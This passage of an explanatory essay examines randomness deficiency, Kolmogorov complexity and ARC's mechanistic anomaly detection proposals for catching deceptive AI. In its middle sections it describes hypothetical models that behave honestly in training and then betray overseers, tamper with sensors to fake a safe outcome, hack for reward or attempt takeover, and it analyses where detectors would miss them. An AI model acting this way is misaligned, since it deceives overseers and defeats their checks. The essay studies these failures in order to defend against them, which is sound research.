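With no explanation, each TRUE output is as surprising as the result of a coin toss, which is 1 bit. Noting that the final gate is an OR takes 1 bit, because it could have been an AND. An OR gate outputs TRUE on three quarters of random inputs, so each output then carries only log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 0.415 bits. The NOT gates in the two halves also match up. On the wires from the inputs, one half has a NOT exactly where the other has none, and on later wires the two halves agree. Describing this takes 15 bits, one for each pair of wires. It makes the halves disagree slightly more often than chance, which raises the probability of TRUE from 0.75 to 0.78125. This helps little until one also notices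 that every AND in one half corresponds to an OR in the other, which takes 7 more bits to describe and explains why every output is TRUE. Since "not (a and b)" is the same as "(not a) or (not b)", the bottom half computes the opposite of the top half, so one of the two is always TRUE.

The 23 bits can be compared with randomness deficiency directly from the definitions, though Hilton does not do so. Let P draw random circuits with this layout, choosing AND or OR for each of the 15 gates and NOT or no NOT for each of the 30 wires into them. Every such circuit has an improbability of 45 bits. The full pattern leaves 22 of these choices open: the 7 gates and 14 wires of the top half, and whether the two wires into the last gate both have a NOT or neither does. A random circuit therefore has the pattern with probability 2²²/2⁴⁵ = 2⁻²³. The 23 bits are the level at which a Martin-Löf test for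 this pattern can flag the circuit.

The circuit's deficiency is at least 23 bits minus a constant and the length of a description of the pattern. For such a small circuit, that may leave nothing. With 1,024 inputs, the same pattern would give 3,071 bits instead of 23, and its description would be hardly any longer. Hilton's circuit probably has no other pattern, because he chose the top half at random and built the bottom half from it. Describing the top half takes about 21 bits, so the deficiency can hardly exceed 45 − 21 = 24.

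However, the 256 bits in the first row cannot be a level in any test against these random circuits, because each circuit has an improbability of only 45 bits. The 256 bits measure surprise against a different P, that of a random list of outputs.

The explanation can also supply a new P. Hilton's circuit is ordinary among circuits that share the full pattern. For single runs, suppose a model outputs TRUE whenever A or B is TRUE, and A was TRUE on all of a million trusted inputs. A being TRUE then explains the trusted outputs. If A is FALSE on a new input but B is TRUE, the output is still TRUE, but A no longer explains it. A test on the output finds nothing, while a test on A can give up to about 20 bits.

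### The choice of reference class

Hilton's bit counts depend on which circuits are treated as possible. If each gate could also have been a XOR or a NAND (which outputs TRUE unless both inputs are TRUE), the final OR would take 2 bits to specify instead of 1, and each of the seven matched pairs of gates would take 3. The full explanation would then need 38 bits instead of 23 for the same circuit. Hilton accepts that the choice of possible circuits, the *reference class*, is somewhat arbitrary, that this is an obstacle to a formal theory, and that the problem remains unresolved.

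The choice of reference class can change the score by far more than a few bits. Most random circuits with many layers always give the same output, according to the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle*, so a circuit that always outputs TRUE is hardly surprising against that reference class. Hilton would allow explanations that use several reference classes, or even subjective ones that match no exact distribution. An inspector could take the lowest score across a short list of plausible classes, as with the coin of unknown bias, but someone would still have to choose which classes to include.

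Surprise accounting resembles the *minimum description length* principle, which selects the model that minimises the bits needed to describe the model plus the bits needed to describe the data given the model. Hilton says the two have the same motivation but solve different problems. Given the 256 inputs and their outputs, minimum description length would select a much simpler circuit that ignores its inputs and always outputs TRUE, whereas an explanation has to account for the actual circuit. A detector also has to account for the actual model, since a simple imitation of the model's outputs would not show the mechanism that produced them.

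### Does every surprising behaviour have an explanation?

An explanation can replace P only if an explanation exists. ARC bases its hope that one does on mathematician Timothy Gowers's *no-coincidence principle*, which holds that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. If 11% of the digits of π turned out to be threes, mathematicians would expect to find out why, though the reason might not amount to a proof.

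ARC's formal version uses reversible circuits, in which every gate can run backwards. Unlike ordinary random circuits, random reversible ones seem to behave like random functions. The circuit turns 3n bits into 3n bits, and the coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and each has roughly a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros. A random function would produce about 1,024 such cases on average, so the probability of none is about e⁻¹⁰²⁴, a surprise of about 1,477 bits.

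The conjecture is that there is a fast checking program that takes a circuit and a hint of moderate length. For every circuit with the coincidence, some hint makes the program accept, but for 99% of random circuits, no hint does. Dunbar and Aaronson propose a version for random neural networks, in which the coincidence is that no input from a given set makes all the outputs negative.

The circuits that the program can accept form a suspicious set with probability at most about 1%, which would fit at level 6 of a Martin-Löf test. ARC's replies in the discussion of *A computational no-coincidence principle* describe the familiar trade-off. If the 99% is moved closer to 100%, the program may flag fewer circuits and has to check each one more thoroughly. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that, under a plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies much stronger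 versions of itself.

One critic in that discussion argues that most truths about simple programs have no reason shorter than running the program. ARC answers that the principle covers only coincidences too unlikely to expect even once among all the cases considered. For example, 10 bits can specify any one of 1,024 cases. If each case has a 1% chance of having some property, about ten will have it by chance, and the principle doesn't require a reason for any of them. ARC also generated small reversible circuits with the coincidence and found an obvious structure in them. This result is encouraging but is weak evidence about networks with billions of weights.

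In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano assesses two claims that must both hold for a detector to work. He calls it very likely that all computational behaviour has a good explanation, but gives less than even odds that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour.

### Separating structure from chance

A good explanation should leave out whatever is due to chance. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a hypothetical circuit with 100 input bits whose output depends only on the first ten. The circuit outputs 1 on 49% of the 1,024 combinations of those ten bits. The explanation should include the dependence on ten bits but not the 49%, since a random function could easily differ from 50% by that much.

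*Sophistication*, an idea that goes back to Kolmogorov, makes this division exact. In the simple version given in *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* (2014), the sophistication of a string x is the smallest K(S) among all sets S that contain x and satisfy

K(x | S) ≥ log₂ |S| − c

where |S| is the number of strings in S and c is a small allowance. The condition says that x has a deficiency of at most c when all members of S are equally likely. Sophistication is thus the length of the simplest P of this kind that makes x normal. A thousand coin tosses have almost none, because they are typical of the set of all strings of that length. A thousand zeros also have almost none, because the set containing only that string is easy to describe.

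*Sophistication vs Logical Depth* (2013) notes that some strings are typical only of sets whose complexity is about equal to the strings' own length. According to *Meaningful Information*, Kolmogorov called these strings "absolutely non-stochastic". They would not count as normal under any simple P.

In the June 2026 overview of ARC's research, Winer suggests that the best way to convey a model's structure is some form of compression inspired by Kolmogorov complexity and sophistication. An unusual set of weights would then count as a typical draw from some other distribution. He gives the example of AlphaZero, a network that learned board games by playing against itself, without any human games. A short program with the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed can reproduce all its weights, so the weights contain almost no information by Kolmogorov's measure. But a reader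 can learn little from that program about how AlphaZero chooses a move, and running it means repeating the training.

Winer's tentative answer is a series of descriptions that starts with the short program, with each later one longer and faster to run than the last. ARC hopes to collect such descriptions during training, since someone could obfuscate the finished weights. Winer calls these ideas half-baked and says ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial example.

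Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, start from the same puzzle and define a version of sophistication for an observer with limited computing time. They consider probability models that run within T steps and select the one that minimises the length of its program plus the average number of bits needed to encode the data with it. The program's length is the *epiplexity*, which measures structure, and the remaining bits measure what looks random to this observer. The output of a good pseudorandom generator has almost no epiplexity, even though a short program produces it, because no fast observer can find the pattern.

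Their selected model is a natural candidate for P, and they can estimate its length from how quickly a neural network's errors fall during training. But they define epiplexity for a source of data, not for a single record, so it can help us choose P but does not score a new record.

None of these methods settles which facts about the outside world to build into P. David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, raises this problem in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. A language model writes "Obama" after "Barack" because "Obama" follows "Barack" in its training data. Nothing inside the model explains this further, so P can include it as a given. But if P can also include as a given that the model behaves well whenever someone asks it to, an explanation built on P could never reveal that the good behaviour was a pretence.

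In a 2026 reply, ARC proposes to prefer simple facts. "Obama follows Barack" takes up a tiny part of the model, while "the model always behaves well when asked" is about as complicated as the model itself, so P would include the first and have to derive the second. By the same rule, P could include the simple fact "the date is before day 50" in Filan's example, which supports Xu's verdict that day 50 is an anomaly. ARC has not yet tested the rule but plans to once it can explain networks that learn from purely computational tasks.

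## Why an anomalous mechanism need not be a harmful one

Even with a well-chosen P and a perfect test, an inspector who sees a flag knows only that something unusual happened. The case for using such flags to keep a model safe has four premises:

1. The trusted data contain almost no outputs that came from bad mechanisms.
2. Harmful behaviour comes from a different mechanism than good behaviour does.
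3. A mechanism that is missing from the trusted data gets a high score.
4. Harmless behaviour rarely gets a high score.

If the first three are true, the test catches harmful behaviour. The last keeps the number of flags small enough for people to check.

### Bad cases in the trusted data

In the interview with Filan, Xu raised the problem of how to know that the diamond is really there in the trusted cases if a model always tries to make it look safe. Xu's tentative answer was to start with a network with random weights. Such a network cannot carry out a coherent plan, so if the diamond appears on camera while it is in charge, the diamond is really there. People could then check whether a more capable network gets the diamond on camera for the same reasons. Xu was unsure how this would work in detail.

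Matolcsi, the former ARC researcher, doubts that any set of trusted data can be both varied enough to be useful and free of misbehaviour. A deceptive model may already have engaged in small, hidden subversion during training, in which case later subversion would not be entirely new.

The formula for δ shows how much such cases weaken a test. Suppose a share q of trusted runs are bad, and let Q be the distribution of their records. Then P(x) is at least q · Q(x), so x is at most log₂(1/q) bits more improbable under P than under Q. A new bad run from Q therefore has probability at most 2⁻ᵐ of scoring log₂(1/q) + m bits or more. If one trusted run in a thousand is bad, log₂(1/q) is about 10 bits, and a test with a threshold of 20 bits catches fewer than one in a thousand bad runs of the same kind. A much bolder act could still get a high score, because it would not be a typical draw from Q.

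### Betrayal for the usual reason

Christiano hopes that a betrayal would involve a new mechanism even if the model had been deceptive all along. In the 2022 post for ARC, he imagines a model that predicts videos but wants to maximise the number of paperclips. During training, it predicts accurately because it must do so to survive. After deployment, it deliberately gives wrong answers to help a robot rebellion. Both behaviours use the same parts of the model. But in training the model always decides to answer honestly, so its answers vary only with its beliefs about the videos, whereas during the rebellion its answers vary with its strategy.

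Matolcsi points out that we could describe both periods just as well by saying that the model always does whatever is most useful for gaining power in the long run. Under that description, it betrays its overseers for its usual reason. Christiano's more recent view gives this objection some support. In *Returning to ARC*, he writes that nothing conceptually surprising has to change between a model that tries to hack into Hugging Face (a site that hosts AI models) to get reward and one that would try to take over the US government. If the trusted data included milder acts of this kind, a takeover attempt might not need a new mechanism.

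Filan made a similar point about people learning a board game. Someone who takes up chess has never thought about tempo or position before, but in broad terms still reasons as usual. A description of normal reasoning broad enough to include chess may also include a model that behaves well until it can take over. Xu called this an extremely valid objection.

The result of a randomness test depends on what the record x contains. If x contains only whether the model chose the action that best served its long-term goals, the answer is yes on every run, so a betrayal scores 0. If x instead contains the model's answer to "could I get away with it?", and that answer was no on a million trusted inputs, the first yes can score up to about 20 bits. The safety argument needs a level of detail at which betrayal is new but learning chess is not, and Matolcsi has never understood why ARC expects such a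 level to exist.

### Different mechanisms that are hard to tell apart

A new mechanism may leave no sign that a practical detector can find. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* illustrates this with Fermat's test for prime numbers. To test a number n, we pick a random number a below n and check whether aⁿ leaves remainder a when divided by n. Every prime passes. Nearly all other numbers fail for some choice of a, but a few, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every a. The smallest is 561, or 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because 2, 10 and 16, the numbers one below its prime factors, all happen to divide 560, the number one below 561.

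Suppose people knew only Fermat's test and used an AI to search for a large "prime" with some further property. If that property were rare among primes but common among other numbers, the search might return a Carmichael number. Similarly, a search for plans that lead to pictures of smiling people might return a plan to tamper with the cameras, and inspecting the model's internal computation might not distinguish it from a plan that makes people smile.

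Mathematicians later found fast tests that exclude Carmichael numbers, so primes are not a true counterexample. An ideal test would also exclude 561 and every larger Carmichael number, since it has unlimited time to find the factors. Christiano knew of no case in which two clearly distinct mechanisms produce the same result and no known efficient method can tell them apart. He still put the chance at only about 20% that some formal version of "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable" is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering.

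### New and harmless

The premise that harmless behaviour rarely scores high seems the weakest of the four. Christiano himself gives a counterexample. The diamond can appear safe because nobody tried to steal it, because a clever defence stopped a robber, or because someone tampered with the sensors. If the trusted data contain no robberies, the clever defence is as new as the tampering. With a million trusted inputs, both could get the same anomaly score of 20 bits from a conformal p-value.

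In Matolcsi's more extreme example, a robber sends a swarm of nanobots to grab the diamond, and the AI guarding the vault builds its own swarm and shoots them down, so the diamond falls back into place. Matolcsi finds it hard to believe that any boundary would class this defence as normal and sensor tampering as anomalous. He even expects flags whenever a robber uses a somewhat different drilling machine, while others at ARC expect them only for more outlandish events. Nobody can settle this disagreement without a working algorithm.

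The limit on false alarms covers only inputs drawn from P, so it does not limit flags on harmless inputs from outside P. Suppose a model handles a million inputs a day and the threshold is 20 bits. Inputs from P then raise at most about one flag a day on average. But if 1% of inputs involve a harmless new situation, they could raise another 10,000 flags a day, each correct in the sense that the input did depart from P.

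For a world that changes slowly, Xu suggests that people inspect each flagged mechanism and add the harmless ones to a list of approved mechanisms. This would not work if a meteor were heading for Earth, because people would want the AI to do something drastic and new to deflect it, and would have little time to check whether the AI was using the distraction to start a rebellion.

The problem also arises in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by simple rules. ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* considers gliders, five-cell patterns that move diagonally across the grid. A glider sets off one sensor and then, 100 steps later, another. In the training data, gliders form by chance from the random starting grid. If a rare structure called a glider gun produces one instead, the sensors respond to a real glider, but an explanation that includes how gliders form no longer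 applies. A detector based on that explanation would flag the glider as an anomaly, even though the scientists in the example wanted to detect gliders however they formed.

### Leaving out rare reasons

In the appendix to ARC's 2022 post, Christiano proposes a rule that allows for a few bad cases in the trusted data. Suppose the diamond appears safe for N separate reasons, which have probabilities p₁, …, p_N on trusted data. Nobody knows which reasons are bad, but people are confident that the bad ones account for at most a share ε of the total. A set S of reasons is *plausibly good* if

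Σ pₖ (over all k in S) ≥ (1 − ε)(p₁ + … + p_N)

The detector flags a new input if at least one plausibly good set fails to explain why the diamond appears safe on that input.

Suppose ε is 1%, and the diamond appears safe in 90% of cases because nobody tried to steal it, in 9.5% because a guard stopped the robber, and in 0.5% because of tampering. The first two reasons cover 99.5% of cases, so they form a plausibly good set. That set does not explain the tampering cases, so the detector flags them. Every plausibly good set must include the guard, because the other two reasons cover only 90.5% of cases, so the detector accepts the cases where the guard stopped the robber. In general, when the reasons are separate, the rule flags every input whose reason accounts for at most ε of the trusted behaviour.

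Harmless reasons can all be rare. Christiano imagines a billion equally common kinds of object permanence, all of them harmless, with ε also set at one in a billion. A new input arrives on which the diamond appears safe because of kind number 79,927,168. The other 999,999,999 kinds form a plausibly good set that does not explain this input, so the detector flags it, and it flags every other input for the same reason.

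A Martin-Löf test could not flag them all. Level 29, for example, can contain only one of the billion kinds. Randomness deficiency also accepts nearly all of them, but it would probably accept sensor tampering too if that were one of the billion kinds. Christiano's rule would catch the tampering, but it would also flag everything else.

Christiano considers such false alarms manageable. One solution is to make ε smaller. If ε were one in ten billion, no plausibly good set could leave out even one kind, so the false alarms would stop. However, people would then have to be confident that bad reasons are rarer than one in ten billion, and confirming this by inspection with 95% confidence would require checking about 30 billion cases and finding no bad ones. Alternatively, the AI could propose plans in which the diamond appears safe for about as wide a variety of reasons as in the trusted data.

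The rule also needs a limit on how finely people may divide the reasons. ARC notes that for any new input, someone could find a property X that the input has but that is rare in training, and split the explanation into cases with X and cases without it. Leaving out the cases with X gives an explanation that covers nearly all the training data but not the new input, so the detector would flag every new input. Tests chosen in hindsight have the same problem. Martin-Löf's universal test penalises them, while ARC hopes to fix one explanation in advance and allow people only to remove parts of it.

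### Two sensors with a shared cause

To accept a clever defence, a detector must ignore how the diamond was kept safe and check only whether it is there. In Xu's words, the diamond should appear on camera "for the normal reason" but be in the vault "for any reason". ARC proposes using two sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. Suppose the diamond is present half the time on trusted data and each sensor reports it half the time. If the sensors were independent, both would report it 25% of the time. In fact both report it 50% of the time because the diamond causes both readings, and the detector checks for this shared cause.

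It does so by searching for an explanation that

- accounts for nearly all of the trusted cases in which both sensors report the diamond, say 99.9%,
- explains the camera's reading on the new input, and
- explains the plate's reading on the new input.

The detector flags the input if some explanation does all this without explaining why both sensors report the diamond at once. An explanation here is a collection of mechanisms, so it can explain each reading but not the pair if it leaves out the mechanism that connects them.

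Xu illustrates this with five levers that cost a dollar each to pull. The first three together build a wall that stops the robber, and the fourth and fifth each turn on one of the two sensors, so tampering is the cheapest way to get both readings. An explanation of the tampering can include each lever's effect but leave out their combined effect, because the two sensors almost never went wrong together on the trusted data. The detector therefore flags the tampering. If the AI builds the wall instead, any explanation of either reading has to include that the diamond is still there, and any explanation of the trusted data has to include that the diamond sets off both sensors. These two facts together explain both readings, so the detector accepts the wall even if nobody has built one before.

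Filan objected that a plan to fake both readings is itself a shared cause. Xu replied that the explanation has to include the plan's detailed steps, which affect the camera and the plate separately, but admitted that this was confusing. It is also unclear what it means to explain a correlation on a single input. As of 2022, ARC had mostly set the idea aside until it better understood explanations in general.

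### Removing parts of a plan

Another ARC proposal, which Matolcsi describes, relies on sensor tampering being fragile. Suppose a model predicts what the cameras will show after the AI carries out a plan. We remove half of the plan's actions and run the model again. If the plan was an honest defence, the AI may no longer lock the door, and the cameras may show an empty vault, but they will agree with each other. If the plan was to tamper with two cameras, the AI may now tamper with only one, so one camera shows the diamond and the other does not. The detector flags a plan if removing some of its actions makes the predicted camera views contradict each other.

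Matolcsi thinks the idea is clever but has several objections. A plan with 100 actions has about 10³⁰ possible subsets, though he expects that some efficient search could deal with this. More seriously, the AI could hire people to do the tampering. They would tamper with every camera, and removing the hiring from the plan would prevent all of the tampering, so the picture would stay coherent either way. ARC might instead remove parts of the explanation, such as the step in which the hired people reach one of the cameras. But Matolcsi does not understand how this would work for an honest defence, whose explanation relies on facts such as gravity being constant. He asks whether removing gravity from the explanation would make the picture incoherent.

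The proposal can also flag honest plans. Suppose a robber tries to steal the diamond and tamper with all the cameras, and the AI defends both the diamond and the cameras. Removing half of the AI's actions lets the robber get to half of the cameras, which makes the picture incoherent. According to Matolcsi, ARC accepts this weakness and has no solution to it. He supports experiments that disturb a model's activations and look for signs of deception, but sees little connection between them and ARC's work on explanations.

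### From departure to harm

A randomness test cannot replace these proposals, because it measures only how far a record departs from P. People's values enter through their choice of trusted data, which gives no guidance about mechanisms outside those data. A complicated but harmless defence could have a higher δ than simple tampering. The definition Keenan and colleagues use has the same limit, since it treats an output as anomalous when trusted samples do not explain it.

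Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, give experimental evidence of this gap between anomaly and harm. They trained language models to answer correctly when the prompt contained a name from one group, such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained a name from another, such as Bob. They then tested four detectors, measuring the probability that each scores a random case of Bob's higher than a random case of Alice's. This probability ranges from 0.80 to 0.93 when the rule's answer is right and from 0.74 to 0.96 when it is wrong, and three of the four detectors do better when it is right. So the detectors pick out the faulty rule about equally well whether or not it has led to a mistake.

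ARC often studies an easier problem, in which an anomaly is any case where a fast model's answer differs from that of a slow, trusted model. The detector has to notice this without running the slow model. Matolcsi is pessimistic even about this version. If the fast model is a chess network and the slow one searches every possible continuation, he cannot imagine how anyone would match parts of one to parts of the other. In the June 2026 overview of ARC's research, Winer lists anomaly detection and a way of scoring how good outcomes are as separate ingredients, and considers the scoring the most neglected part of the agenda.

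Until someone supplies such a standard, people have to judge the flagged cases themselves. When a betrayal is flagged, Christiano would shut the model down and retrain it on that case. He notes that this may not be enough if even a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe, or if people cannot tell good from bad in the flagged case.

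## Why no algorithm can compute the ideal score

An inspector who has chosen a null distribution P, a record and a threshold still cannot run the ideal test. The test's score, randomness deficiency, depends on K, the length of the shortest program that outputs the record, and no algorithm can compute K for every record. The proof turns the Berry paradox, an old word puzzle, into a program.

### Berry's paradox as a proof

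There are only finitely many phrases of up to twenty syllables, so some numbers cannot be described by any of them, and one of those numbers is the smallest. But the phrase "the smallest number that cannot be described by twenty syllables or less" has nineteen syllables and seems to describe that number. This is Berry's paradox. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) shows how it becomes a proof once "description" means a program.

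Suppose someone had a program M that computes K(x) for any string x. We could then use M inside another program:

1. Go through all strings in order, starting with the shortest.
2. Use M to compute K for each one.
3. Print the first string for which K is more than 1,000,000, and stop.

Such a string exists, because there are only finitely many programs of up to a million bits and each prints at most one string. If M takes 50,000 bits, the other instructions take 5,000, and writing down the number 1,000,000 takes about 41, the new program is about 55,000 bits long. Yet it prints a string that supposedly has no program of a million bits or fewer, so M cannot exist. A longer M would not avoid the contradiction, because we can raise the limit as far as we like, and each doubling adds only 2 bits to the program.

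The same argument also rules out a program that computes guaranteed lower bounds on K(x) that rise without limit, even if most of them are far too low. With such a program, we could search for the first string with a lower bound above a million and get the same contradiction. Shen (2015), in *Around Kolmogorov complexity*, concludes that every computable lower bound on complexity stays below some constant. Vitányi (2020), in *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?*, proves that an algorithm that may decline to answer, but is right whenever it does answer, can answer for only finitely many strings.

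### A score that can only rise

A search can still approach K from above. The inspector takes every program up to about the length of the record, gives it a description of P as input, and runs it for a fixed number of steps. The inspector notes the shortest program that has printed the record, then raises the step limit and repeats. After each round, the score is the record's improbability minus the length of the shortest program found so far.

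Suppose the record is the first 500 binary digits of π, written twice, and P is a fair coin. The search might go as follows, with invented lengths and times.

| Time limit (steps) | Shortest program found so far | Length (bits) | Score so far (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | Copies out the whole record | 1,010 | −10 |
| 10⁵ | Copies out the first half and repeats it | 530 | 470 |
| 10⁷ | Computes the digits of π and repeats them | 430 | 570 |
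| 10²⁰ | The same program | 430 | 570 |

With a threshold of 20 bits, the inspector can flag the record as soon as the second program stops. Finding a shorter program later would only raise the score, so the flag will never need to be withdrawn. The record could still be a rare draw from P, but its deficiency is certainly high, up to the usual constant.

This requires P to be computable. If we could only approach P(x) from below, our first estimates of x's improbability would be too high, and we might have to withdraw early flags.

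The 570 in the last row may not be the final score, since a 200-bit program for the same record may still be running. A record without any pattern would stay at −10 forever, but a record whose pattern takes 10³⁰ steps to reproduce would also score −10 in every row. Shen writes in his survey of randomness tests that we will ultimately discover a property that makes a string non-random, but we can never be sure that there is none.

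An algorithm can approximate δ(x) from below but not from above. A guaranteed upper bound on δ(x) would give a lower bound on K(x | P*), and no algorithm can guarantee lower bounds on K(x | P*) above some fixed constant.

### How long to wait

No algorithm can calculate a waiting time T(n) that is long enough for the search to finish on every record of n bits. If one could, we could compute K by running the search for T(n) steps, but K is not computable. For any proposed algorithm, we can even construct a record for which the wait is too short, by taking the first n-bit string that no program shorter than n bits prints within T(n) steps. Such a string exists because there are fewer than 2ⁿ programs shorter than n bits.

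After T(n) steps the search has found no saving, so the score it gives the string under a fair coin is at most 0. But the previous paragraph describes the string completely. If a program based on that description takes 5,000 bits and n is a million, the string's deficiency is at least 995,000 bits. An inspector who stopped after T(n) steps would miss a record that is almost as anomalous as a million-bit record can be.

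The *busy beaver* number BB(n) is the longest running time of any program of up to n bits that eventually stops. We have to run all programs of up to n bits for this long before every one that will ever stop has done so (*Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited*, 2015). BB(n) eventually outgrows every function that an algorithm can compute.

Even tiny programs can run for a very long time. A Turing machine is a simple theoretical computer that follows a table of instructions, and a table for a machine with six internal states and two symbols fits in under 60 bits. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, a six-state machine discovered in June 2025 runs for more than 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8 steps before stopping. Let A be a tower of powers, 10 to the 10 to the 10 and so on, with eight tens. Let B be a tower with A tens. The machine runs for more steps than a tower with B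 tens. The most steps a six-state machine can run before stopping is still unknown.

Most searches would converge far sooner. A program that prints a thousand zeros stops almost at once, and *Algorithmic statistics revisited* (2015) points out that the search can converge at very different speeds for strings of equal complexity. But the inspector has no general way to tell from a record how long its search will take to converge.

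### Why a proof cannot clear a record either

*Information-Theoretic Limitations of Formal Systems* (Chaitin, 1974) shows that, without waiting for the search, a mathematician could prove the absence of a hidden pattern in only a limited number of records.

A *formal system* consists of axioms and rules of inference, and a program can list all its theorems by checking every possible proof. Suppose this program is f bits long. A slightly longer program can search for a proof that some particular string has complexity above N, then print that string. If N is larger than the length of this second program, any string it prints has complexity below N, so the theorem it found is false. A system that proves only true statements about complexity therefore cannot prove that any particular string has a complexity much above f.

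For the usual systems of arithmetic, it is enough to assume consistency, meaning that the system never proves both a statement and its negation. If the theorem were false, some short program would print the string, and the steps of that program would give a proof of the theorem's negation.

Bédard gives an example using ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics. If a 5,000-bit program can list ZFC's theorems, then ZFC cannot prove that any particular string has complexity above roughly 5,000 bits, even though nearly all 6,000-bit strings do. Shen roughly estimates that this limit is at most 100,000 bits for the usual systems. After a million tosses of a fair coin, the best upper bound anyone could prove on the deficiency would then be about 900,000 bits, although the actual deficiency is below 20 bits with a probability of more than 99.999%.

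Such unprovable truths are easy to produce but impossible to confirm. Tossing a coin enough times almost always produces a string whose complexity is above the system's limit, but *On Constructivity and the Rosser Property* (2016) proves that no algorithm can take an arbitrary consistent system of this kind and return such a string.

Chaitin also proves a version that applies directly to clearing records. A system with f bits of axioms can prove that a string has no program shorter than itself only if the string has fewer than f + c bits, where c is a constant. Clearing even one incompressible billion-bit record this way would take about a billion bits of axioms.

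Chaitin shows that adding an axiom that states a single number would be enough to find the exact complexity of every string with a program of up to n bits. The number is how many programs of up to n bits eventually stop. If we knew it, we could run all of these programs until that many had stopped, and their outputs would give us the complexities. The number takes only about n + 1 bits to write down, but no algorithm can find it for every n, and using it would take roughly BB(n) steps.

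In practice, confidence that a record is normal has to come from information outside the record. If the inspector knows that a record came from P, a high deficiency is very unlikely and no search is necessary. But with a deployed model, the detector is supposed to determine whether the record came from P.

### What an uncomputable score is good for

It may seem pointless to define anomalies by a number that nobody can compute. But half of the definition survives in practice, because any compressor gives a lower bound on the deficiency. If L(x) is the length of the compressed record, then

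δ(x) ≥ −log₂ P(x) − L(x) − c

where c is roughly the length of the decompression program. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes the underlying point about K: an explicit program establishes an upper bound, even though we cannot in general certify that it is the shortest.

The limit on false alarms again needs no correction for c when the score is −log₂ P(x) − L(x), as long as the inspector fixes the compressor in advance and no compressed file is the beginning of another. Suppose a record has a −log₂ P(x) of 1,000 bits and compresses to 940, which gives it a score of 60 bits. The probability that a normal record scores 60 bits or more is at most 2⁻⁶⁰. This limit holds whether the shortest program that outputs the record has 939 bits or 39.

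The number of anomalies the compressor misses remains unknown. Vitányi argues that a good compressor comes close to K for natural data, assuming such data contain no complicated mathematical constructs like the digits of π. This assumption seems reasonable for temperature readings but less so for a trained model, since an attacker can choose a trigger that no ordinary compressor can distinguish from noise.

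Vitányi also cites a computable approximation for data from a known class of sources. The probability that its error exceeds k bits falls exponentially with k. An inspector could use it to clear records from that class with high confidence, but an anomaly may come from outside the class, where the guarantee doesn't apply.

More surprisingly, Vitányi's survey reports that an algorithm can quickly produce a short list of programs that includes one almost as short as the shortest program that outputs the record. The list's length grows only as a fixed power of the record's length, while the number of possible programs grows exponentially. K is still not computable, because some programs on the list may run forever and the inspector cannot tell which.

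Designers can also use the ideal score to check practical scores. *Toward Universal Laws of Outlier Propagation* acknowledges that Kolmogorov complexity is not computable but defends it as a guide. It requires that scores be comparable across different kinds of data, that they not grow along a chain of effects, and that the score of a whole system divide among its mechanisms. Designers can test whether a proposed score meets these requirements without computing K. In the same way, δ showed why a likelihood score is wrong when it ranks a word with no ones as the most normal.

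This defence seems right for designing tests and interpreting flags, but it doesn't justify calling a record normal on the basis of a low approximate score.

### Real models are finite

No algorithm can compute the ideal score, even though a trained model and its records are finite. Computing the activations for one input takes a fixed number of steps, but K puts no time limit on the programs that might describe those activations.

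For records of one fixed length, a finite table lists K for each record, and some program contains that table. But an inspector would still have to find the entries, and doing that for every length would require a general way to tell which programs never stop.

A fixed time limit removes this obstacle. The *time-bounded complexity* K^t(x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x within t steps, and we can compute it by running every candidate program for t steps. A memory limit also works. A computer with 1,000 bits of memory in total has only 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states, so a program on it either stops within that many steps or repeats itself forever.

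The search would still take impractically long. There are about 2.5 × 10³⁰ candidate programs of up to 100 bits, so a computer that tested 10¹⁸ of them per second would need about 80,000 years to test them all for a single 100-bit record. Each further bit would double the time, and a record of a large model's activations can have many millions of bits.

Flagging a record also remains easier than clearing it. Someone who guesses a short program for the record can confirm within t steps that the program produces it, but clearing the record requires ruling out every program short enough to flag it.

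## What detectors with limited computing time can miss

An inspector can make randomness deficiency computable by limiting how long the programs that describe a record may run. The score becomes

δ^t(x) = −log₂ P(x) − K^t(x | P)

where K^t(x | P) is the time-bounded complexity of x, given the inspector's own program for P.

A time limit excludes some programs and adds none, so it can only lower the score. The limit on false alarms therefore holds for every t, and the only drawback is missed anomalies. The previous section's example record, 500 binary digits of π written twice, scores 570 bits if t is long enough to compute the digits, but only 470 if there is just time to copy them. Complexity theorists call the number of bits lost in this way *computational depth*, and *Depth as Randomness Deficiency* (Antunes, Matos and colleagues, 2008) relates it and similar measures to deficiency.

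The same limits apply to compressors. According to *Algorithmic statistics* (2016), for any compressor there is a computable time limit t at which K^t is at most a constant longer than the compressed file. Changing the universal machine still lengthens programs by a constant number of bits, but it may now also slow them down.

The time limit t restricts how long a program can run, but not how long it takes to find that program. The number of candidate programs doubles with each added bit of length, so an anomaly can have a short, fast description that no inspector could find in practice.

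### Records that pass every fast test

A *pseudorandom generator* is a program that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a much longer string that looks random. A toy version starts with the seed `1000` and makes each further bit the XOR of the bits three and four places before it:

`10001001101011110001`

This string has ten ones and starts with a 1, so it gets level 0 on both the test that counts ones and the test for leading zeros. But only 16 of the 2^20 strings of length twenty follow the rule, one for each seed, so a test for the rule flags them at level 16. The generator is weak because this test runs quickly.

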